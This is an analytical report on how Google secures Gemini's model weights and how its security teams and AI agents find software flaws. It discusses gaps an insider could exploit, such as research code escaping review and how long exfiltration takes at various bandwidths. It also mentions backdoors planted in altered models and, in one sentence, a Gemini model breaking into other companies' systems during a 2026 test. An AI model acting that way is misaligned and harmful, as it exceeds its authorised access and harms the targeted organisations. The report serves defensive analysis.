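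Exceptions are another weak point. Google allows grace periods in which a device can break a rule and keep its access, and grants longer exceptions to teams with unusual needs, such as developers who work on old versions of Android. Some systems cannot use the proxy because they need very fast connections or communicate in a way it can't handle. Gonçalves and O'Malley also expected that Google would always need some privileged networks for maintenance and emergencies. Osborn and colleagues reported that every exception to Google's network rules had a named owner and an expiry date, which should keep the number down. Each exception may be sensible, but a determined attacker would still look for them. AI research seems likely to need more exceptions than most office work because it involves huge data transfers and experimental hardware.

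Authorised people are the hardest to guard against. Linwei Ding, who stole secrets about Google's AI hardware, was a Google engineer with a working login. BeyondCorp can keep such a person out of other teams' systems, and its logs can help investigators afterwards. But it mainly controls who gets in, and does little to control what they do with a file once they have opened it. RAND's SL3 addresses that gap by requiring software that makes copying hard.

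The risk from insiders also grows with the number of people who have access, which some of RAND's experts wanted to keep to a few dozen. Google's BeyondCorp papers and posts from 2016 and 2019 don't state how many people have access to its own models, and Hansen didn't give Congress a number either. They also don't state whether a second person has to approve a request to read or copy weights.

The closest thing they describe to requiring a second person's approval is a procedure for changing access rules. A team that owns a service can propose to widen or narrow access to it, and the system can approve low-risk changes automatically. If the team wants to open the service to less trusted devices, it has to work out a solution with security engineers. The engineers can catch a careless rule, but the procedure doesn't require a colleague's approval when a researcher who already has access copies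 the weights. If it did, an attacker would have to bribe or deceive two people instead of one.

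## The path of model weights through Google's chips and data centres

Training a large model takes weeks or months, so engineers regularly save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, in case something fails. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual route of a checkpoint. It goes from the training machines into a model hub, a store from which other teams load it to train it further or put it into a product. Copies can accumulate along the way, and one saved near the end of training would be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

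BeyondCorp checks the researcher who starts a job. Once the job is running in a data centre, other controls determine what it can read. Google has described these controls in detail, mostly in papers last updated between 2024 and 2026. The papers cover infrastructure that all of Google's services share, and rarely mention model weights. DeepMind uses the same infrastructure, so the standard controls almost certainly apply to Gemini, but it is often unclear whether the stricter, optional ones do.

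### Titan and the machine

The first control protects a server's firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before the operating system loads. An attacker who can alter the firmware can hide from everything that runs later. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes a chip, Titan, that sits between a processor and the memory that holds the processor's firmware. When the power comes on, Titan keeps the processor from running, tests itself and verifies its own firmware. It then checks the digital signature on the processor's firmware, and lets the processor start only if the signature is valid. The processor may be a server's main one or an accelerator, a chip for heavy calculations such as machine learning.

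Titan also gives each machine an identity that is hard to fake. During manufacture, the chip generates a secret and burns it permanently into its circuits. The factory equipment records a matching public key but never receives the secret, and the whole process runs automatically with nobody in the room. When a server joins Google's network, Google can compare its chip with the factory records. Google also ties the server's credentials to that chip, so an intruder who takes over one server can't use its credentials on another.

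Someone with physical access might still tamper with the wiring between Titan and the processor. To make that harder, Google also uses Caliptra, a root of trust built into the processor's silicon. It covers CPUs (general-purpose processors), GPUs (the graphics chips on which most other companies run AI) and TPUs, though Google doesn't say which generations of TPU have it.

These checks confirm that a machine is genuine and started with approved software, but not that the person using it should have the weights. If an authorised employee runs a job that copies a model, Titan won't stop it.

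### Binary Authorization for Borg and the code

Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's machines. It launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Google Cloud. A check called Binary Authorization for Borg, or BAB, decides which programs may run under which identity. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out the default process:

1. An engineer writes a change to a program, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
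2. A locked-down build system turns the source code into a runnable program. It also produces a signed record of exactly what went in, so any later change to the program invalidates the signature.
3. Someone submits the program to Borg as a job, asking for it to run under a particular service identity, such as that of a storage system.
4. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults BAB. If the code and its settings meet the policy for that identity, Borg Prime gives the job a certificate that proves the identity to other services. If they don't, the job doesn't start, even when the person submitting it has permission to run jobs.

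Suppose an engineer who helps run Gemini's servers wants to add code that sends the weights somewhere else. Under BAB's default policy, a colleague would have to approve the code first. The colleague might not notice what it does, but Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, which would help investigators find out who wrote it. BAB gives the same protection if an outsider has taken over the engineer's account.

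In an emergency, staff can run unreviewed code if they give a reason, and BAB then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A few services are exempt from the check when a job starts. BAB also re-examines running jobs at least once a day, but when it finds one that breaks the rules, it alerts the owners and leaves the response to them.

The most important exception for DeepMind is research. Google acknowledges that human review before a program runs does not suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code". A researcher might change an experiment twenty times in a day, and waiting for a colleague to approve each version would slow the work badly. Google compensates with other controls, but has not described them. Research code often has to load a model's weights, so human review, the best-documented barrier to a rogue program, may be missing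 from the daily work of many people who handle weights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues give further reasons why training is harder to control than ordinary software. A training run often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record of them all. Restarting is so expensive that many training libraries let staff feed new data or code into a run already in progress. The specialised chips make it harder to confine the job in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. These observations are about AI development in general, but they come from Google staff who were extending BAB to AI and had probably met the same problems at Google.

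### Whether weights count as sensitive

Google controls a job more or less strictly depending on the data it can access. It requires Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) for identities with access to user data or other sensitive information, and its definition of user data includes "proprietary or business data". On a plain reading, that covers Gemini's weights, but nearly all the examples in Google's papers are about the people who use its products.

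The question also affects which machines a job may share. Google, in a description updated in June 2026, sorts jobs into four classes:

| Class | What it contains | Where it may run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | A small set of systems critical to all of Google's security, such as those that manage identities | Dedicated machines |
| Sensitive | Jobs that could cause widespread outages or can read sensitive product data, "like user or customer data" | Production machines |
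| Hardened | Support jobs that use BAB or a sandbox | Production or development machines |
| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines |

The separation guards against a program that exploits a flaw in the operating system or processor to spy on other programs on the same machine. Google accepts that one job might compromise another on a development machine, and tries to keep the damage from spreading further. It also acknowledges that some experiments, which it says involve no sensitive data, must always run without BAB. An experiment on Gemini's weights shouldn't fall into that category. It belongs on a production machine, away from untrusted code, if Google classifies it as sensitive, but the weights could end up beside much less trustworthy programs if a team classifies it as an ordinary experiment. Google has not published which class DeepMind's training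 and research jobs belong to.

### Permission to read the weights

A running job still needs permission to open a checkpoint. Google Cloud explains that the owner of a service can list the other services that may contact it. Services identify themselves through ALTS, Google's system for authenticating and encrypting calls between services. An intruder who took over a server that handles YouTube videos should not be able to read Gemini's weights just by requesting them, because the storage system should reject a request from the wrong identity.

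Jobs can share an identity, though, and Google lets only the employees who run a service start jobs under that service's identity. Those employees are typically a team of reliability engineers for a public product, but could include most of the researchers on a research project.

Google Cloud also exempts some traffic within a data centre from encryption, but only for high-performance workloads whose data stays inside the building's layers of physical security. Google says separately that some machine-learning infrastructure protects traffic with its own, unpublished method. Training a frontier model is an obvious candidate for either arrangement. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a single training cluster can contain up to a million chips, and the chips have to exchange data constantly. Even if that traffic is unencrypted, someone would have to be inside the data centre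 to tap it.

Google has a set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe, for employees who administer these systems. They include approval by a second person, which the published accounts of BeyondCorp don't mention. Each service runs under an identity called a production role, and without NoPe, members of that role can read, change or delete everything it owns. Under the stricter settings, nobody is a permanent member. An employee who needs access must give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the membership usually expires in less than a day. For routine work, employees use tools that carry out only a fixed set of commands. Risky commands, such as those that read or delete data, also need a colleague's approval. Most staff can no longer log in to a production machine and run any command they like.

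NoPe has spread in recent years. In the June 2024 version of the same description, Google wrote that "many other" services besides the foundational ones used the highest levels of NoPe and BAB. By June 2026, Google had changed this to "most", with exceptions recorded in a risk register. Google names databases, storage products and Borg as examples, but neither version mentions Gemini or DeepMind.

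The highest level would suit the servers that run Gemini for users, because people rarely need to access them, but it would be harder to impose on research. A database administrator can usually work without access to customers' data, but someone studying how a model works needs to load its weights, sometimes many times. Google could still require these researchers to use software that lets them run experiments without copying the weights, as RAND recommends for SL3. Google's infrastructure papers describe components it could use to build such a system, but don't show that DeepMind has one.

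### Encryption in storage

Google encrypts data before writing it to a drive. It keeps the keys in a central key management service and never stores them permanently on the machines that hold the drives, so someone who steals a drive can't decrypt the files. Before releasing a key to a storage server, the service can require proof from Caliptra that the server is genuine and running approved firmware. When it does, a server with altered firmware can't decrypt the files either. When a drive wears out, Google wipes it and verifies the result twice, or shreds it.

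None of this stops a job that has permission to read the file. Google Cloud says the storage system encrypts user data by default. Google's own models use the same storage, so they are probably encrypted too, but Google's papers don't confirm this.

Google also keeps a catalogue of its models and datasets. Each entry records a model's owner, location and size, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Employees can search the catalogue and request access to what they find. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this is convenient for developers. The catalogue also helps security, because Google can't protect all copies of a model without knowing where they are. However, a searchable list of models and their locations would be useful to an intruder too.

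In 2024 Google was starting to attach signed records to its models to stop tampering. Each record links a model to the service account that trained it. Google (2025) warned that someone with access to a model hub could alter the weights slightly, or add a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain inputs. With signed records, Google could detect that an insider had replaced a model. Checkpoints are less well protected. Google's public signing library can sign them during training, but this is off by default because the files are huge and signing them causes delays.

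Signatures do not prevent theft. A stolen copy of Gemini would carry the same valid signature as the original, so the thief could confirm that it was genuine. Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly leave confidentiality out of their paper, but they mention that Google has comprehensive logs of access to data. A log showing that an account had opened every file of a large checkpoint for the first time would be more useful against theft than any signature, if someone was watching for it.

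### The building and the rack

Google protects its data centres with six layers of physical controls, including vehicle barriers, cameras, biometric checks and laser-based intrusion detection. Google also rents space in other companies' data centres, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the landlord's security.

The remaining risk is a technician who is authorised to be there. To limit what that person can do, Google removes or disables unneeded ports and, in some places, locks racks inside alarmed enclosures. If the rack door and then a machine's case open unexpectedly, the programs on that machine can wipe their sensitive data while the network cuts off the rack. Google says this prevents an attacker who reaches a machine from extracting any data. That is a strong claim, because the system must detect the attack correctly and react in time, and Google doesn't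 specify how many racks have the full set of protections. Still, physical theft from these buildings looks far harder than misuse of a valid account.

### Weights in use on a TPU

A TPU cannot work with encrypted weights. To answer a question, it multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the actual values of the weights, billions of times over. So encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but the machine has to decrypt them before the TPU can use them.

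Fully homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid this, because it allows a computer to calculate with data that stays encrypted throughout. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, judged the technique too slow for AI by many orders of magnitude. It concluded that the maker of the hardware must be trusted for the foreseeable future, because the maker could always build in a way to extract the data. The review concerns users' data, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

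Confidential computing is the practical alternative. It keeps the data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, where the chip can read the unencrypted values but an administrator who controls the machine shouldn't be able to. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running inside, so that another computer can refuse to send data or keys to the wrong program.

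Google offers something close to this on TPUs, but its one documented purpose is to protect users' data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with security and privacy "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The platform is available from Trillium, the sixth generation of TPUs, onwards.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) lists confidential computing options for customers who rent Google's machines. They run on Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, but the list includes no TPU product. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple also used Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs when it extended its private AI service to Google Cloud. Google had apparently not made confidential TPUs a standard product by June 2026, even though it was using similar protections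 in one of its own services.

### Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute is the service that uses the hardened TPUs. Some phone features handle very personal material, such as messages or whatever is on the screen, which Google used to process on the device. The largest Gemini models won't fit on a phone, so Private AI Compute sends the material to Gemini in a data centre while keeping it hidden from Google's staff. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service's first uses were better suggestions on the Pixel 10 phone and summaries of recordings in more languages.

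The phone encrypts the request so that only an approved server program can read it. That program runs in a trusted execution environment. Google's key store helps it decrypt the request only after Borg Prime has checked the program's attestation. The program then passes the request over an encrypted connection to the hardened TPUs, where Gemini produces an answer. The system discards the user's data at the end of the session. Administrators can't log in to these machines, even in an emergency, and rules block outgoing data unless Google has specifically allowed it. Relays run by other companies hide the phone's network address, so even a successful intruder would struggle to pick out a particular person.

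Google paid for an outside review of the system, and has published less about most of its internal security. Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review (*Public Report*, 2025). Anderson and colleagues found several flaws, but rated the most notable ones low-risk or hard to exploit. They concluded that the system gives users strong protection against malicious insiders. It can't protect them against Google as a whole, because the company could make Borg Prime approve a malicious program. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform that the service's ordinary processors depend on.

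Users might reasonably want their prompts shielded from Google as a whole, but Google needs to protect Gemini's weights only from individual employees and from outsiders using their accounts. The main limitation that Anderson and colleagues identified therefore matters much less for weights. If Google used the same design for weights, so that only approved programs could decrypt a model and nobody could log in to the machines, the result would resemble what RAND asks for at SL4.

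The machines that run Private AI Compute must hold a copy of a Gemini model. They are locked down and limit outgoing data, which probably helps protect that copy, but Google promises this protection only for the user's data. The same weights presumably also exist in the model hub and on other servers, and a thief would look for the least protected copy.

A prompt is also much easier to hide than model weights. Private AI Compute uses the prompt once and deletes it, and no employee has a reason to read it. Google has to keep weights for months or years, and researchers have to test them, change them and make new versions. Denying every employee access would protect Gemini very well but prevent DeepMind from improving it. Private AI Compute is good evidence that Google can build strong protection around a TPU, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind's researchers work under that protection.

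### What designing the chips changes

A company that runs its models on another company's chips has to trust the chipmaker's design, firmware and speed in fixing flaws. Google designs its own TPUs, server boards and security chips, so it can choose which firmware they accept, withdraw a faulty version from all its data centres at once, and leave out connectors that an intruder might use. Fewer outsiders need to know how the machines work or write the software closest to the hardware. Anderson and colleagues said that the hardware maker must be trusted, and for Gemini that maker is mostly Google. This helps Google protect its own secrets, but it is a problem for users who want privacy from Google.

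Google still depends on other companies. Outside factories make its chips, and even Titan receives its identity in a contractor's building, though Google's automated equipment controls the room. AMD makes processors for Private AI Compute, and other companies make many of the drives. Titan can detect altered firmware from a dishonest supplier, but a deliberate change to a chip's circuits would be much harder to find.

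Designing its own chips also means more Google employees could do harm, since the people who write TPU firmware could in theory weaken it. Fewer outside researchers can examine a TPU than a processor that anyone can buy. Google offsets this a little by contributing to open-source designs for roots of trust, including Caliptra and OpenTitan, which draws on Google's experience with Titan.

### How long it takes to copy a model

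Once a thief has access to the weights, the size of the file is one of the few remaining obstacles. Google doesn't publish the size of its largest Gemini models, but a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up 2 terabytes (TB). There are eight bits in a byte, so the thief would have to move 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, the transfer would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, a hundred times slower, it would take about 18.5 days.

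Engineers often shrink a finished model by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantisation. At one byte per weight, the same model would occupy 1 TB and take half as long to copy.

| Outgoing speed | 2 TB model | 1 TB version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 22 hours |
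| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 9.3 days |

A limit on outgoing data slows theft, which gives defenders time to respond. The Aurora attackers took Google's source code in less than two days. In two days at 10 megabits per second, they would have copied only 216 GB of the 2 TB model, about a tenth. Part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a security team that noticed the transfer in the first week would probably have prevented most of the damage.

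Such a limit need not affect customers, because text is tiny compared with weights. A 750-word answer takes up about 4,500 bytes, so the 2 TB model is as large as some 440 million answers. A group of servers that only sends out text could serve many people over a connection that would take a thief a long time to copy the weights through. The limit has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the protected machines, because ten connections at 10 megabits per second would together move the file in less than two days. It also has to be close to the machines that hold the weights, because nobody would notice an extra 2 TB in Google's total traffic.

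Research makes this harder because teams need fast connections to move checkpoints between clusters and data centres. A practical arrangement would allow fast transfers between approved stores and restrict transfers to anywhere else. Google can block outgoing data by default, as it does in Private AI Compute, where NCC Group reviewed part of the configuration. For the rest of Google's network, the infrastructure overview mentions outgoing filters only as a defence against forged network addresses. Google may well limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold Gemini's weights, but its infrastructure papers don't describe such a limit.

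A thief could avoid the network by carrying the weights out, since 2 TB fits on a pocket-sized drive. Google says the metal detectors at its data centres are accurate enough to catch people leaving with storage media, and a drive taken from one of its servers would be unreadable without the key. The weights are therefore most exposed wherever a fast connection leads to a machine outside these buildings.

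Limits on outgoing data do very little to protect algorithmic insights. A program of 50,000 lines, at about 40 characters a line, is 2 megabytes and would take less than two seconds to send at 10 megabits per second.

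## Project Zero and the search for unknown software flaws

BeyondCorp and the controls in Google's data centres depend on software that may have flaws. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a researcher's browser, for example, may be able to take over an approved laptop without stealing a password. Google's Project Zero team looks for such flaws and presses the software's makers to fix them. Most of its work protects the general public, but DeepMind benefits because its staff use many of the same products. Since 2024, DeepMind has also supplied AI models that do part of the searching.

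### Why Google founded it and whose software it examines

Evans (2014) announced Project Zero in July 2014. Some Google engineers had already been looking for flaws in other people's software part-time, and Evans said this work had helped uncover Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Google would now hire people to do it full-time, with the aim of reducing the number of people harmed by targeted attacks. Evans said attackers had used zero-days, for example, to spy on human rights activists and to conduct industrial espionage. Operation Aurora, which began with a zero-day, had involved both.

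Evans set no limits on whose products the team could examine, as long as large numbers of people depended on them. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its recent reports, showed 44 that were open and within their deadlines. Apple had received 33 of them, Samsung and Google three each, and Cisco, AMD and the software company Ittiam Systems the rest. Three-quarters of the flaws were in code that handles images. Phones often open an image automatically when a message arrives, so a flaw in that code can let an attacker into the phone before the owner has touched anything.

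Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a software maker has 90 days to release a fix for a flaw. If it does, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to update. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless it has agreed to a grace period because the maker can finish within 14 more days. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days, with up to three days' grace.

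Before Project Zero, Google's researchers let software makers set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, since updated). By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws by the deadline. Project Zero gives Google's own products no special treatment. In November 2026, six of the flaws reported that year were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's Android software or Pixel phones.

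Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chipmaker may fix its driver months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update, and the phone maker can learn from the early notice that a fix is coming.

### How a fixed flaw helps DeepMind

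DeepMind benefits whenever Project Zero gets a flaw fixed in something that Google's staff or servers also use.

| Product | Example of Project Zero's work | Why it matters to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | Google fixed three flaws in early 2026, in 12 to 58 days | Staff reach internal tools through a browser |
| Apple's phones and laptops | 33 reports open in November 2026 | Some staff are likely to use them |
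| The kernel (core) of the Linux operating system | Developers fixed five flaws in 2026, in 7 to 31 days | Google's servers run a version of Linux |
| Processors | Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program read data it shouldn't, published after 216 days | Several teams' jobs can share one server |

The browser is probably the most important of these, because a malicious web page is a common way to take over an approved laptop. The 2026 list has no entries for Borg, TPU firmware or the storage systems that hold models. Google's red teams and other internal staff have to find flaws in those systems.

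DeepMind doesn't get early warning of the flaws Project Zero finds in other companies' products. Project Zero shows its unpublished reports only to its own members and a few Google engineers who work with it part-time. When it finds a flaw in macOS, the people who defend Google's laptops normally wait for Apple's fix like everyone else. Project Zero acknowledges that this can be awkward within Google. It argues that other people discover most flaws anyway, so Google gains more from being good at installing fixes than from early access to one team's findings.

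### Why a state can still get in

An attack on a modern browser or phone usually needs a chain of flaws. One might let the attacker run code inside the browser, and another might let that code escape to the rest of the device. If Project Zero gets either one fixed, the chain stops working until the attacker finds a replacement. Finding one can take a lot of skilled work, and a criminal group with only one chain might give up or choose an easier target.

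When a flaw is fixed, a state that was using it may already have others that can do the same job. Project Zero makes a similar point when it defends publishing details of unfixed flaws. It argues that any attacker skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack without the report. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it also means that fixing the flaw would not have stopped that attacker. Project Zero makes attacks by RAND's OC4 and OC5 groups more expensive, but it can't give Google much assurance that they will fail.

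Fixes also take time to reach users, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. BeyondCorp's checks for missing patches help with the delay, but attackers are getting faster. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reported in November that the framework had needed no human involvement. Google has separately described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. If AI makes new flaws easier to find, attackers will also replace the ones that get fixed more easily.

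### Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. Project Zero and DeepMind built it in 2024, starting from an earlier Project Zero experiment. Attackers often find new flaws by studying old ones, because a mistake in one part of a program may also appear in a similar form elsewhere. The team had the agent take the same approach, giving it a recent change to a program's code and the programmer's note about it, then asking it to look for related problems that nobody had fixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). The agent could read the code, write test inputs and run the program in a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs.

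The first real target was SQLite, a small database program found in a huge number of phones, browsers and apps. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, examined a function that used column numbers to decide where in a short list to store a value. SQLite gives one special column the number −1. The function didn't handle this case, so it calculated a position of −2 and wrote to memory in front of the list. An attacker could probably have exploited this error. The agent found a one-line database query that crashed the program, then explained the cause. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the flaw reached an official release.

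Years of fuzzing had not found the flaw, partly because the standard test setup left out the feature that contained it. The team then fuzzed a version with that feature for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find it. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer designed for that program would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep did at the time.

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, using leads from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, had found a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google Cloud said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* gave the flaw's public identification number, CVE-2025-6965. But the claim that attackers were about to use it depends on Google's word, and SecurityWeek's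 *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to explain how Big Sleep had stopped them. If Google's account is right, an AI agent can use intelligence about hackers to decide where to look, which is much more efficient than searching everything.

By August 2025, Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in programs such as the video software FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. A Google spokesperson said in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* that the agent found and reproduced each one without help, and that a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. Twenty appears to be the last total Google has announced for Big Sleep alone. It is certainly too low now, but the newer figures from Chrome combine the results of several tools.

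### CodeMender

Finding more flaws creates more work for the people who have to fix them. CodeMender, an agent that DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes fixes. According to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), the agent first traces a crash to its cause, which may be in a different part of the program, then changes the code and tests whether the change works. Another AI tool compares the old and new versions for accidental damage, and CodeMender corrects its work if the tool finds any. At the time of the announcement, human researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

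CodeMender can also make code safer before anyone finds a flaw in it. In libwebp, an image library, it added instructions that make the program check the limits of its memory. An attacker had earlier used a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owner clicking anything. The new checks would have made that flaw unusable.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that fuzzes open-source programs. Maintainers of projects written in C and C++ can now receive a proposed fix along with the report of a memory flaw. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that many maintainers are overwhelmed by AI-written patches that take more time to check than they save. Google's engineers therefore review each fix, and projects can refuse it.

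Chrome is the best-documented case of Google using these agents on its own code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender check all changes to the browser every 24 hours, and that in May they blocked more than 20 flaws, including a critical one. Another Gemini-based agent found a flaw that had been in Chrome for over 13 years. The flaw could have let attackers who already controlled the part of the browser that displays web pages read files on the user's computer. On a DeepMind researcher's computer, those files might include unpublished work.

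Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security flaws in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That total includes all fixes, regardless of who or what found the flaws. Many of the flaws were probably hard to exploit, but the total gives a rough idea of how many a well-funded attacker could choose from. Fixing so many also creates a new problem, because the fixes appear in Chrome's public code before most users receive them, often several weeks before. The developers are testing two security updates a week to shorten the delay.

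### Gemini 4 Argon as a defensive tool

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and offered it first to vetted defenders. It announced wider access on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google says the model can find serious flaws, confirm that they are real and fix them without human help (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). The vetted defenders and Google's internal teams can use a version without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking-related requests.

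Google's most striking example comes from Wiz, which used Argon to examine public infrastructure. The model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, so outsiders can't check the example.

Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, and tied for first place. Google also reported results from internal tests of finding flaws, which covered code in 20 programming languages. Wiz tested the model on live websites without showing it their source code. Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google's specialised security model, at finding flaws and producing evidence that they were real.

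Argon also rewrites old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It replaced 32,000 lines in libgav1, Google's video decoder, for which Project Zero had two open reports in November. Google has not said publicly whether the rewrite removed those two flaws. A much larger rewrite, of more than 800,000 lines for the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, was still being audited and tested when Google announced the model.

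### What DeepMind gives and what it gets back

In Big Sleep and CodeMender, DeepMind supplies the security organisation with models and many of the researchers, while Project Zero contributes its knowledge of how attackers find and use flaws. Most of the benefit goes to people outside Google. In September 2026 Flynn, whose job includes DeepMind's own security, launched the Fairwind Program for outside defenders. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the programme had more than 650 partners and would give them access to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber together with CodeMender. The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* include background checks on each organisation and a rule that only its security staff may use the model.

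DeepMind gets some of the benefit of Project Zero's work through safer browsers and open-source code. Chrome alone ships about 1,700 third-party components to users, and Google's internal systems presumably use some of them too.

Google has not reported using these agents on the systems that hold Gemini's weights. In describing Big Sleep and CodeMender, it has named Chrome, open-source projects and customers' code. Hansen described both agents to Congress as ways to strengthen cyber defence in general. Google's internal teams have the less restricted version of Argon, but Google hasn't said which teams, or what they examine with it. Argon has helped change software across Google's data centres, but the reported purpose was to free more than 300 terabytes of memory.

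Google checks Chrome every day, so it probably checks Borg and its storage systems at least sometimes, and it has good reason not to publish what it finds there. If it does run the agents on those systems, they could help DeepMind much more directly than Project Zero's public work does, because they would be looking for flaws an intruder could use to reach the weights.

These abilities help Google's defenders, but they also make the weights more worth stealing, so the models need more protection. A thief with a copy of Argon could strip out its remaining safeguards and use it to search for zero-days in any software, including the Linux and Chrome code that Google relies on. A Gemini model already broke into other companies' systems during a 2026 test.

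## Mandiant, the Threat Analysis Group and the copying of Gemini through its answers

Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group study the people who exploit the kinds of software flaws that Project Zero looks for. Google has combined the two groups' intelligence work in the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). GTIG's clearest public contribution to DeepMind concerns attackers who use distillation to copy some of Gemini's abilities without breaking in.

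### The two groups and their successor

When an organisation finds an intruder in its network, it can hire Mandiant to work out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have access. Because Mandiant works for many victims, it can recognise the same hackers from one case to the next. In 2013 it traced break-ins at 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese army.

Google's Threat Analysis Group tracked government-backed hackers and could study attacks that passed through Gmail and other Google services. In January 2021 it exposed North Korean hackers who had posed as security researchers online, befriended real ones and sent them files containing malware, an approach that could also work on AI researchers.

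Sandra Joyce is vice president of Google Threat Intelligence, according to Google Cloud. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the group's task as countering threats to Alphabet, its users and its customers. These threats include government-backed hackers, zero-day attacks, online propaganda campaigns and serious cybercrime. The task covers DeepMind as part of Alphabet, but it also covers the users of all Google products, including Gmail.

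Mandiant still sells investigations under its own name. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant, described criminals who steal organisations' logins for AI models in the cloud. The victims face fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google also learns from these client investigations what stolen access to a model looks like.

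### How intelligence becomes protection

An investigation usually produces indicators of compromise, which are traces of a particular attacker, such as a web address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. GTIG gives the indicators from its February report to registered users for free. Google's defenders can block the addresses and search the company's network for the same traces, a practice called hunting. Capable hackers change their addresses and files often, so it also helps to know their habits. Google's red team copies these habits in its exercises.

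Google has another source of intelligence because hackers use Gemini. In late 2025, a group that GTIG calls UNC6418 asked Gemini to find email addresses and login details for particular people. Soon afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. If a group made a similar request about DeepMind's engineers, Google might be able to warn the engineers before the first phishing email arrived.

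Other cases suggest how attackers might target DeepMind's staff. North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes someone who tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer, partly from photographs. It also warns that a group called TeamPCP has begun attacking AI software and the components it depends on, to get into the networks of organisations that use them. This warning may be especially relevant to DeepMind, whose research code presumably relies on many outside components.

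When GTIG finds hackers using Gemini, Google disables their accounts. DeepMind then uses the findings to improve its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious requests, and to train Gemini to refuse requests like the hackers'. This is the best-documented way DeepMind uses GTIG's work, but it protects against misuse of Gemini, not theft of the model.

GTIG can also give software makers early warning of attacks. In the May report, it described criminals planning a mass attack with a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. GTIG told the maker about the flaw, possibly before the criminals could use it. DeepMind would benefit from such a warning only if Google used the tool.

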